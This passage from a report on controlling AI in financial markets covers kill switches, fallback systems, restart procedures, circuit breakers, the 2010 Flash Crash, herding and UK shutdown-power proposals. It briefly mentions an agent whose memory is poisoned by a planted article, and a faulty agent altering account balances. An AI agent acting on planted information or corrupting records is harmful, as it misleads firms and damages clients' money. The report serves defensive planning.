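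If daily volatility rises to 6% and volume halves in a stressed market, the same formula gives a price move of 2.7% and a cost of $5.4 million. In a panic, volume can instead rise while resting orders disappear. The higher volume then lowers the formula's cost estimate even though buyers are harder to find.

The formula also leaves out the speed of the sale. On 6 May 2010, an algorithm sold $4.37 billion of US share-index futures in about 20 minutes. Two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours. With the volume and volatility that Kyle and Obizhaeva report, the square-root rule gives a fall of about 0.13%, but the price fell 5.12% in five minutes and then recovered. Traders were already nervous that day, so the sale probably does not explain the whole fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed made the temporary part of the fall larger.

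The closest large precedent for closing a rogue program's positions involved a human trader. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel had secretly built up €50 billion of European share-index futures. The bank sold them over three days, and the regulator let it delay the announcement so that it could sell quietly, since traders who know a firm has to sell can sell first and buy back later at a lower price.

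The sale amounted to about 28% of one day's trading in European shares and index futures. Under the square-root rule, a sale of that size would lower prices by about 0.6%, while European shares fell 9.4% from the previous close to their low on the first day. By the end of the sale, the bank had lost €6.4 billion on the positions, including earlier losses.

It is not clear how much of the fall the bank caused. It blamed very unfavourable market conditions and pointed out that its trades made up no more than 8% of turnover on any one futures exchange. Kyle and Obizhaeva's own model, in which large orders move highly liquid markets much more than the square-root rule implies, predicts a fall of 10.8%. That is close to what happened, but the same model predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when the actual fall was 25%.

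The square-root rule is good enough on an ordinary day to rank positions and decide which can be closed immediately. In a crisis, a firm should allow for costs several times the square-root estimate and rely more on a rule for pausing the sale than on any cost forecast.

### A fallback system that works without the AI

While the AI is off, somebody has to manage the remaining positions, pay margin and handle clients' orders. A fallback system covers only these tasks, so it can be simple. Fixed rules that reduce positions and a screen for entering orders by hand may be enough. Simple code is easier to test, and staff under pressure can predict what it will do.

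The fallback needs its own code, login and price feed, because otherwise the fault that stopped the AI may stop the fallback too. The two may also be linked in less obvious ways. For example, a conventional selling algorithm may depend on a volume forecast that the AI produces every five minutes. If the same coding agent wrote both systems, both may contain the same mistake. The firm can find most of these links by switching off the AI and every forecast and file it produces, then running the fallback for a day.

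The same exercise shows whether the firm has enough people. If three traders can each close 20 positions an hour, they need ten hours to close 600, which is longer than the trading day. The firm can then train more staff, automate the easiest closures or limit the AI to fewer positions.

The yearly test in Article 14 is too infrequent for a system that nobody otherwise uses. Suppose some change breaks the fallback about once every two years, at random, and only a test reveals it. The chance that the fallback is broken when the firm needs it is then about 21% with yearly tests and about 2% with monthly ones. Giving the fallback some ordinary work, such as trading a few quiet shares all year, is better still, because staff will then notice most faults within a day and stay familiar with the system.

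### Market makers that have agreed to quote

A market maker may also have promised a venue to keep quoting. Under RTS 8, the EU standard on market-making agreements (Regulation 2017/578), firms that follow a market-making strategy have to post both buying and selling prices during at least half the trading day. If the trading day lasts eight and a half hours and the firm quoted for two hours before the stop, the fallback has to cover another two and a quarter hours.

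The standard excuses a firm from quoting in exceptional circumstances, including technical problems that prevent it from managing its risk prudently. A firm that has just stopped a faulty quoting model can reasonably claim this exemption, so the obligation to quote is no reason to delay the stop. The claim is weaker if the outage lasts for days because the firm never built a fallback.

Fallback quotes can have wide spreads and small sizes, as long as they meet the terms agreed with the venue. They can also help close the position the AI left behind. If the firm owns 3,000 unwanted shares, the fallback can set its buying and selling prices a cent lower than usual, so that it sells more often than it buys. This takes longer than an outright sale but keeps a buyer in the market, which matters most when other market makers are stopping too.

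### Clearing, settlement and payments

A trading firm that stops mainly hurts itself, and others can usually trade without it, but a clearing house or payment system that stops hurts everyone who relies on it. In the speech *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, counts payments among the vital services that the financial system has to keep providing. CPMI-IOSCO's *Recovery of financial market infrastructures* (2014), guidance from a group of central banks and securities regulators, warns that the disorderly failure of an important clearing or payment system could cause severe disruption across the financial system.

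Suppose bank A owes B €100 million, B owes C the same amount and C owes it to A, but only A has the cash. If A pays first, B and C can pass on the same €100 million, which settles all three debts. If A's payment software stops, none of them gets paid. At a central counterparty, a stop can prevent the collection of margin. If its members hold $50 billion of positions that lose 2% and it cannot calculate margin that day, it fails to collect $1 billion that it may need if a member goes bankrupt.

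The operator of these systems should be able to switch off the AI without interrupting the service. Conventional code can keep the accounts, calculate margin and move the money, while models forecast cash needs or predict which deliveries will be late. If the cash forecast is unavailable, the operator can hold a larger fixed reserve for a few days.

Fraud screening is a harder case because the model decides which payments to release. If it stops, releasing every payment lets fraud through, and holding every payment shuts down the service. The bank could instead switch to a fixed rule, such as releasing payments to people the customer has paid before and holding payments above £1,000 to new recipients for staff to check. Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) mentions that UK firms may delay a suspected fraudulent payment by up to 72 hours. This helps with individual cases, but a model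 failure is not by itself a reason to suspect every customer.

Payment mistakes are also harder to undo than trading mistakes because of settlement finality. A final transfer is irrevocable and unconditional, so the sender cannot take it back, even in bankruptcy. This lets the recipient use the money safely. But if an AI system sends €5 million to the wrong account, the sender has to ask for it back and may need to go to court, whereas a firm that bought the wrong shares can at least sell them to someone else. Most of the protection in payments therefore comes from limits applied before the transfer, because a kill switch can only stop payments that are still waiting.

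### Recovering within two hours

*Principles for financial market infrastructures* (CPSS-IOSCO, now CPMI-IOSCO, 2012), which sets international standards for clearing, settlement and important payment systems, aims for critical systems to resume within two hours of a disruption and for settlement to be completed by the end of the same day. QA Financial reported that later guidance on cyberattacks kept the two-hour target even for "extreme but plausible scenarios", while recognising that some operators might have to redesign their systems substantially to meet it.

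An operator can meet the target after an ordinary hardware failure by keeping an up-to-date copy of the system in another data centre. The copy helps much less if an AI system or an attacker has been changing the records. Suppose a faulty agent starts altering account balances at 9:00 and staff notice at 13:00. The second data centre has copied every wrong balance within seconds, so the operator has to go back to the 9:00 records and reprocess four hours of genuine transactions. At ten times normal speed, that takes 24 minutes, but staff must first work out when the damage began and which transactions were genuine.

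Regulators are now considering more drastic options. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild core systems quickly on empty machines ("bare metal"). She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which began in 2022.

By October, the Bank of England was working with banks on such plans, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). The article describes bare-metal systems as independent systems that take over if the main ones are compromised, which is closer to Breeden's separate backup than to a rebuild. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has also urged G20 finance ministers to prepare to rebuild critical systems and data from scratch, according to The Insider's *Глава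 Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам*. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

A separate backup is faster, but it costs almost as much as a second system and may have the same faults as the first if it runs the same software. A rebuild removes anything an attacker or a faulty agent left on the machines, if the copies it uses are clean. But it is slow, because copying 200 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes about 56 hours. In two hours, the operator could copy about seven terabytes, so it has to decide in advance which balances and programs to copy first. The two approaches work best together, with a small separate system handling the most urgent payments while staff rebuild the main one.

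### AI agents that initiate payments

Limits matter most when an agent can start a payment itself. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In that case, the bank cannot tell whether an unusual purchase was forbidden.

An agent's owner can give the bank a mandate to check the agent's payments against. For example, the mandate might let the agent pay three named suppliers up to €2,000 at a time and €5,000 a day until the end of the year. If a fault makes the agent send the same €2,000 payment repeatedly in one day, the bank accepts the first two and refuses the third. Only a person can add a new supplier. The owner can stop the payments by cancelling the mandate at the bank, even if the agent is still running.

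GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a live example that keeps a person in the process. In September 2026, the payments company let an agent help donors set up regular gifts to the British charity Trussell. The agent discussed the donation in a chat window, but the donor confirmed it on a GoCardless payment page and could cancel it at any time. The company is describing its own product, and the case is an easy one because the donor is present for the whole conversation. The limits above matter much more for an agent that pays bills while its owner is asleep.

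The UK is still developing its rules for AI agents in finance. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA's planned framework will cover an agent's identity, the authority its owner has given it, accountability and execution. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and how they would establish what the agent is allowed to do. The Treasury has also consulted on how the rules for authentication, consent and liability should adapt, and that consultation closed on 6 October.

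A trading firm should be especially careful with an agent that pays margin. If the agent overpays, the firm may run short of cash elsewhere. If the firm stops the agent and nobody takes over, it can default on a payment it could easily afford. Before the agent starts work, the firm needs to name someone who can make the payments by hand and give that person bank access and a list of the deadlines.

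### Restarting the AI

RTS 6 has no separate article on restarting, although Article 14 calls for timely resumption of trading where appropriate. Several other rules in RTS 6 apply to steps in restarting.

The firm first has to complete the reconciliation with outside records that RTS 6 already requires. If the firm's system shows 12,000 shares but the venue and the clearing member both show 12,500, the firm has probably missed a trade report. If it restarted the AI without correcting this, the position limit would allow 500 shares too many, and an order to sell everything would leave 500 unsold. A payments firm that skips this step may pay people twice. If 6,200 of the 10,000 payments in a file were final before the stop, running the whole file again would repeat those 6,200.

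Finding the cause can take much longer, particularly with a language model that does not make the same mistake every time. If the fault appears in 2% of attempts, a firm that repeats the task 20 times has about a 67% chance of missing it, and would need about 150 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Staff should therefore save the agent's inputs, memory and logs before anyone restarts or repairs it.

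Searching for the cause is worthwhile only while it costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent. Suppose each hour without the AI costs €20,000 and a repeat of the fault would cost €2 million. Three more hours of investigation would cost €60,000, which is worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of a repeat by more than three percentage points. If the cause remains unknown, the firm can leave the AI off and continue with the fallback, or restart it with limits low enough that the firm could afford a repeat.

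The next step is to restore a version that the firm has tested and knows worked before the fault. For AI, a version includes the trained model, its settings, its written instructions and its stored memory. If an agent read a planted article last week, yesterday's backup may still contain the false information. The firm also has to check that every machine received the same version, since Knight's fault began with one server that did not. Repaired code is a new version, and a substantial repair needs the tests and authorisation that RTS 6 requires for an update.

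When trading resumes, the AI should first run on live data without sending orders, because many models need recent prices that they missed during the stop. It can then start with the low limits from its original pilot, which also guard against it rebuilding positions too quickly. If the AI's target is 40,000 shares and staff sold them all during the stop, it may try to buy them all back in its first minute. Staff should decide separately what to do with any orders or tasks left in a queue, because the reasons for them may no longer apply.

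Restarting an unchanged version may fall outside the RTS 6 rules on authorising and recording changes, but the firm should keep the same kind of record. It should include who approved the restart and when, which version is running, what staff believe caused the fault, what limits apply and what would trigger another stop. If the cause is still unknown, the firm should record that too, so that nobody later raises the limits believing the fault is fixed.

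## Stopping trading across a market

When many firms' systems go wrong at once, no single firm can solve the problem by stopping its own. Venues, clearing firms and regulators can also stop trading, but none of their existing powers is specific to AI.

### Who can stop what

RTS 7, the EU standard for trading venues, also applies in the UK as the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). Under Article 18, a venue must be able to suspend the access of a member or an individual trader. It can act on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a clearing member, the regulator, or a central counterparty whose rules provide for this.

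The conditions for cancelling resting orders are narrower. The venue must be able to use its kill function when a member asks for help because it cannot delete its own orders for technical reasons, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension that the venue or the regulator initiated. Article 18 doesn't specify what happens to the orders when a clearing member requested the suspension. A clearing member should agree on this with each venue in advance, because it may have to guarantee any resulting trades.

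| Who acts | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Stop its own systems and ask the venue to cancel orders it cannot delete | Other firms' orders |
| Clearing member | Ask for the suspension of a firm it clears | Firms that clear elsewhere |
| Central counterparty | Ask for a suspension, if its rules provide for it | Trades it does not clear |
| Venue | Suspend members, cancel orders and pause trading | Other venues |
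| Regulator | Have a venue suspend a member | Venues outside its jurisdiction |

Each use of these powers suspends one member on one venue, so stopping 30 firms that each trade on five venues would take 150 suspensions. A circuit breaker is much faster because it halts trading in the instrument for everyone, whoever caused the problem.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

In the United States, every share has a price band around its average price over the last five minutes. The band is usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares and for some shares near the close. If the average is $20, a large company's shares can trade only between $19 and $21. If the best offer falls to $19 and the offers at that price haven't traded or been withdrawn within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses on all US exchanges for at least five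 minutes.

Because the band follows the average, it stops sudden jumps but not steady declines. A share that loses 1% every minute stays within 5% of its recent average, yet after half an hour it is 26% cheaper.

Market-wide halts compare the S&P 500 with its previous close, so a slow decline triggers them too.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Level if the previous close was 6,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
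| 7% | 5,580 | A 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

The halts cover shares and options, and the futures exchanges stop trading share-index futures at the same time. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. In the EU, RTS 7 requires each venue to have its own mechanisms for managing volatility and lets it keep the exact settings secret, so no common threshold stops trading at all venues.

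### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US regulators introduced the price bands and the current thresholds after share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September.

Investors were already worried about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., resting orders to buy the main S&P 500 future, the E-mini, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began the sale described in the previous section. It wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, which the regulators valued at about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned.

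Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If panic then raised the volume to 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even though buyers were becoming scarcer.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The mutual fund company's algorithm starts selling |
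| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed traders who had bought from it start selling too, and the future falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange CME pauses the future for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the future begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

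By the time of the pause, orders to buy the futures contract had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related markets, had spread the selling to shares by buying the cheaper futures contract and selling shares.

Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved so far. Staff then had to decide whether the data were correct and how much more risk they could take. Some firms widened their spreads, others traded less, and some withdrew. In some shares, the only orders left were placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected to trade, and a few shares traded at a penny while others traded at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

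CME's pause triggers automatically when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level) and push the future's price outside a set range. Firms could still send orders during the five-second pause, and buyers came back. The individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the future had started to recover. That supports using short pauses, though the future might have recovered anyway.

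The market-wide halts in force in 2010 required a fall of at least 10%, so they did not trigger. At its lowest point, the S&P 500 was about 8.6% below the previous close, a fall that would stop trading for 15 minutes today.

### Disputes over the cause

CME rejected the official report's emphasis on the mutual fund company's order. It pointed out that the order was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in the futures contract, and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. Nanex, a market data company, examined the algorithm's trades and argued that it mostly placed resting orders and waited for buyers, which would make it a less aggressive seller than the report suggests.

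High-speed traders are the other main suspected cause of the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) used records of individual accounts and found that the most active of these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They buy and sell quickly and hold little overnight, so they could not absorb a sale of this size. On that evidence, they did not start the crash, but the market had come to rely on them to absorb large sales, which they were never going to do.

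In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with spoofing that they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They blamed the combination of market conditions and a large, badly executed sell order.

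Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara developed a measure of one-sided trading that they said was unusually high before it. Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated the measure and found that it peaked after the crash, which would make it useless as a warning. These disagreements matter for a market-wide stop for AI because regulators with complete records and plenty of time still could not agree on who or what to blame.

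### Selling early to avoid being trapped

A circuit breaker can encourage the selling it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a trader owns €1 million of shares and expects them to reopen 4% lower if trading halts. Selling immediately costs 0.5%, or €5,000. If the chance of a halt is 10%, waiting costs €4,000 on average, so the trader keeps the shares. If the chance is 20%, waiting costs €8,000, so the trader sells. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold for a halt, which gives the next trader a reason to sell.

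*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, models a trading halt mathematically. Investors in the model disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. Nobody can adjust a position during a halt, so the optimists have to reduce their borrowing before it begins. The price near the threshold therefore depends more on the pessimists, even if they own little of the market. In the model, the circuit breaker lowers the share price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the threshold. This explains how a magnet effect can arise, but not how large it is in practice.

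Tests of the magnet effect in real markets have given mixed results. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied shares in Taiwan, which could not move more than 7% in a day, and found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit led to a five-minute auction, and prices near the limit tended to turn back. Traders facing such a short auction have much less reason to rush than traders who may be stuck until the next day.

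China's experience in January 2016 looks most like a magnet effect. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, trading paused about 12 minutes after the market opened. Within about two minutes of trading resuming, the index's fall reached 7%, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell before the market closed. But shares were already falling for other reasons, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the rule.

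The US halts of March 2020 went better. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The exchanges were partly judging their own rules, but there was no repeat of what happened in China. The wider gap between the first two US thresholds may be one reason.

### When many firms stop together

Kill switches can also spread stress when many firms stop trading at once, because the rest of the market may have very few orders left to trade against. After Knight Capital's loss in 2012, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported industry concern that attempts to shut down rogue algorithms could backfire.

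Suppose a share has ten equally large market makers, and a sale of a certain size normally lowers its price by 1%. Four of them have set their systems to stop after a 1% fall. The remaining six can absorb less, so a second sale of the same size lowers the price by about 1.7%. Three more firms stop at 1.5%, so the next such sale lowers it by about 3.3%. This happens even though every system has worked as designed and each firm had a sensible reason for its threshold.

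The Flash Crash shows that this can happen, since so many systems stopped by themselves that some shares had no real buyers. The remedy, pausing trading in individual shares and funds, caused a similar problem on 24 August 2015, when US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in more than 470 of them. Market makers in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, could not work out what a fund was worth when trading in some of the shares it held had paused. Several funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

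None of this justifies keeping a faulty system running. But firms could avoid some of the danger by basing their stops on evidence of a fault, such as trades that match no order, rather than on a price fall that every other firm can also see.

### How shared models could cause herding

Herding means investors act alike because they copy each other or respond in the same way to the same information. If 20 firms use unrelated models and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing from the market in a given hour, the chance that ten or more withdraw together is about one in 90 million. If ten of them rely on the same model, which always gives them the same answer, the chance is at least 5%.

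Firms can end up close to the second case without buying the same model. Different models may be trained on the same price history, use the same news feed, or be designed to limit losses. An outage at one supplier can also stop several firms from trading at the same time. Counting suppliers is therefore a poor way to judge how similarly the firms will behave. A better test is to give all their systems the same bad news in a simulation and compare the orders.

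Herding can also be rational. Suppose everyone has a private clue about whether a share will rise, and each clue is right 70% of the time. You have seen two people buy because their clues pointed to a rise, but yours points to a fall. Weighing all three equally still gives a 70% chance of a rise, so you buy, and nobody learns what your clue was. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and herded less than people had. However, they could be led to herd when it was profitable if their instructions explicitly guided them to maximise profit.

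Most trading firms would want their agents to maximise profit, so the second result may be more relevant to markets than the first. Neither result shows how often agents herd when their own orders move the price.

### What simulations show so far

The most detailed recent simulation concerns investors leaving a fund, not traders on an exchange. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to keep their money in a mutual fund or withdraw it early. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so investors who leave impose costs on those who stay.

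A made-up example shows why this can lead to a run. A fund has 100 investors with €1 each, and its assets will grow by 10%. To pay €1 to an investor who leaves early, it has to sell assets worth €1.25. If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with €1.10. If 50 leave, those who stay get only about €0.83 each. Staying is better if no more than 26 investors leave, so each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

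Anand and colleagues compared language models with investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion experiments described earlier. They varied how strong the fund's assets were, whether the fund could default, and whether investors knew its true condition or received slightly different private signals about it.

| Conditions | Q-learning investors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
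| The fund is clearly weak or clearly strong, with no default risk | All leave a weak fund and stay in a strong one | The same |
| The best choice depends on the others | Nearly all switch from staying to leaving at one level of fund strength | They disagree about what others will do, so only some leave |
| The fund may default | Too many leave, even when staying would pay | Default risk makes little difference |
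| Each investor gets a private signal | Some keep leaving when staying would be better for everyone | They agree more closely on when to leave |

The Q-learning investors withdrew too often because they learned from a few defaults to avoid staying, the same kind of learning error that made the simulated traders too cautious. The language models calculated the average return instead of learning from losses, but models given identical instructions formed different beliefs about the other investors. Replacing Q-learning with language models could therefore make withdrawals less excessive but more unpredictable.

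These findings can't be used as estimates for real markets. The investors had one choice to make, the designers fixed the payoffs, and there was no order book, clearing house or human trader to step in. Anand and colleagues also did not test a trading halt. If anything, their set-up suggests that a halt has a drawback, because investors may still be able to ask a fund for their money while the exchange is closed and the fund can't sell shares to pay them.

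Project Logos comes closer to trading. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. A project summary, BIS's *Project Logos*, adds that the partners want to test how market stress amplifies the effect and what interventions could change the agents' behaviour.

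BIS's planned outputs include the simulation software and observations of the agents, and it described the project as ongoing when it last updated the page in June. The results will concern the choice of investments over time, but a stop that has to work within seconds also depends on how agents place and cancel orders.

### The Bank of England's question

The Bank of England's interest in a market-wide stop grew out of this work on herding. In the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. In April, Breeden told MPs in a letter that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Bruce, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). At that point the committee thought firms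 had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that threatened the system.

In her June speech, Breeden listed questions the simulations could explore. One was whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which could restrict or halt all trading during a meltdown caused by faulty AI. Others were whether markets that use AI agents are already resilient enough, and whether an agent's goals could include public policy objectives. Breeden raised the market-wide stop as a research question and proposed no rule, trigger or new legal power.

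She also thought autonomous agents might need more sophisticated governance, and said the Bank was exploring this with the AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology firms and universities that the Bank runs with the FCA. The group's discussions have no official force, and the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) warn readers not to take members' views as an indication of future policy.

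In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, argued for testing AI models before and after deployment and then establishing "credible points of intervention". He said regulation may follow but is not the right place to start, according to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). A trade-press headline used the more dramatic term "kill switch" (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*), but the passages in The National are about AI in general and do not describe a switch for trading. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

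### What a stop for AI alone would need

Stopping only AI trading would first require identifying AI orders. EU law already requires venues to make members flag orders from algorithms and identify the algorithm behind each one. But these labels don't show whether an ordinary algorithm is following an AI forecast, which is how most AI in trading is used. A broad definition of AI orders would cover nearly every professional order, while a narrow one would miss orders based on a faulty forecast shared by a dozen firms.

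A register that records the model, version and supplier behind each algorithm would be more useful. If one supplier's model were faulty, venues could stop the algorithms that depend on it and leave the rest running. Firms would have to keep the register up to date, and a firm that expects a stop would have some incentive to describe its system as conventional.

The authorities would also need to see orders from many firms and venues at once. Each venue has its own orders in real time, but regulators in the EU and the US normally receive firms' transaction reports by the next working day. That is too late to help during a five-minute crash, though it is soon enough for an investigation. The official report on the Flash Crash, for example, took almost five months.

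Someone also has to choose what triggers a halt. A fall in prices is easy to measure but doesn't show the cause. A trigger based on trading volume would have singled out high-speed traders in the worst 14 seconds of the Flash Crash, when they accounted for about half the volume but bought slightly more than they sold. It would be better to measure each group's net sales and look for evidence of a fault.

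Even a good test would often wrongly flag AI as the cause if AI faults are rare. If 5 out of 100 sharp falls came from faulty AI, and a test flagged 90% of those but also 20% of the others, it would flag about 4.5 real cases and 19 false ones. Only about one in five flags would be correct. In the European sell-off of May 2022, for instance, the orders came from a trader's typing mistake and a conventional algorithm, so stopping AI trading would have been the wrong response.

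Legal authority is clearer for a total halt than for a selective one. The SEC can suspend all trading on US stock exchanges for up to 90 days if the President does not object. Article 18 lets a UK or EU regulator have a venue suspend a member, but suspending a member over one faulty AI could also stop its sound systems and its trading for clients. A power to stop a named model everywhere would need new rules on who may use that power, how long a stop lasts and whether a wrongly stopped firm gets compensation.

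Any such power would also apply only within one country. A London venue could block an agent's orders while the agent kept selling the same company's shares in New York, or index futures in Chicago. Regulators would need to agree in advance how to coordinate, because there would be no time to negotiate during an incident. Cryptocurrency venues trade 24 hours a day, and some would probably not take part.

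### Halting everyone instead

A selective stop has a serious drawback compared with a total halt, because it removes AI buyers along with AI sellers while other investors can keep trading. If the order book contains orders to buy 10,000 shares within 1% of the current price, and AI systems placed the orders for 7,000 of those shares, the stop leaves orders for only 3,000. If frightened investors then sell 5,000 shares, the price falls by more than 1%, whereas the full book could have absorbed the sale within that range. In a total halt nobody can sell, and buyers have time to return.

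| | Stop AI orders only | Halt all trading |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cause | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Buyers | AI market makers leave while other people keep selling | Nobody can trade |
| Hedges | Firms may be left half hedged while prices move | Everyone has to wait |
| Sound systems | People and conventional algorithms carry on | They stop too |
| Experience | None | Decades, with mixed results |

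A selective stop makes the most sense when a fault is confined to one model and lasts for days, because closing the whole market for that long would be hard to justify, and reopening it with the faulty model still connected would start the problem again. It makes the least sense in the first few minutes, when nobody knows the cause and mistakes are most expensive.

A sensible compromise would use circuit breakers and kill switches in sequence. An ordinary circuit breaker could halt all trading before anyone identifies the cause. During the pause, firms would use their own kill switches on any system that shows signs of a fault, and venues would suspend members that cannot control their own systems. An auction would then reopen the market without the faulty systems. A fifteen-minute pause is long enough only if firms already know which of their algorithms use which model. The approach needs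 little new law and does most of what a special AI switch would do.

It would not deal with a faulty model that trades slowly and never triggers a halt. In that case, the supplier could warn every firm that uses the model, and the firms could switch to their fallback systems one at a time.

### Powers to shut down data centres or AI systems

The UK Parliament has considered a far less targeted power, though not specifically for trading. In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment and the government did not. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have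 had to give them as much notice as possible, and they could have challenged the shutdown decision in the High Court.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, agreed that the safeguard was necessary but said it did nothing about the UK's dependence on foreign technology companies. The government resisted the amendment and replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

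The government has since added AI provisions of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. A few days later, the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new clause from the government that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection could help find a dangerous model before a crisis, but it would not stop one that is already trading.

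Shutting down a data centre would be a poor way to stop a market crash. A trading program's resting orders would stay at the venue, and the firm running it could lose the tools it needs to cancel them. Every other customer in the building would lose service, possibly including banks and payment companies, while an agent hosted abroad would carry on trading. The worst of the Flash Crash was over in minutes, so there may be no time to give operators notice, as there would be for a danger that builds up over days.

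The power could still be useful if an AI system were attacking banks or exchanges and nobody could stop it any other way. Losing a data centre for a day might then be the smaller harm. The power's supporters had this kind of emergency in mind, and the objections above are about using it to stop trading.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests cutting off an agent's access to money instead. If agents depend on payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT, withdrawing that access could act as a kill switch, just as banks already block payments to people under sanctions. For a trading agent, the broker or clearing firm could play this role, since it can block one customer's new orders in seconds and still accept orders that close positions. Neither firm needs to know where the agent is running, but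 if the agent has accounts at four brokers, each account has to be blocked separately.

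## Assigning responsibility and checking that the controls work

Brokers, venues and regulators can stop a firm's trading, but the firm's own staff can usually act sooner. To do so reliably, they need to know which decisions are theirs and have a tested way to stop trading.

### Who decides what

RTS 6 and ESMA's guidance largely settle the first two rows of this table. The others are a suggestion.

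| Decision | Who makes it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new version | A person named by senior management | Risk staff review the test results first |
| Set or raise a hard limit | Trading, risk and compliance staff together | The trading desk cannot change the setting |
| Stop one strategy | Any trader or risk monitor on duty | Nobody needs permission |
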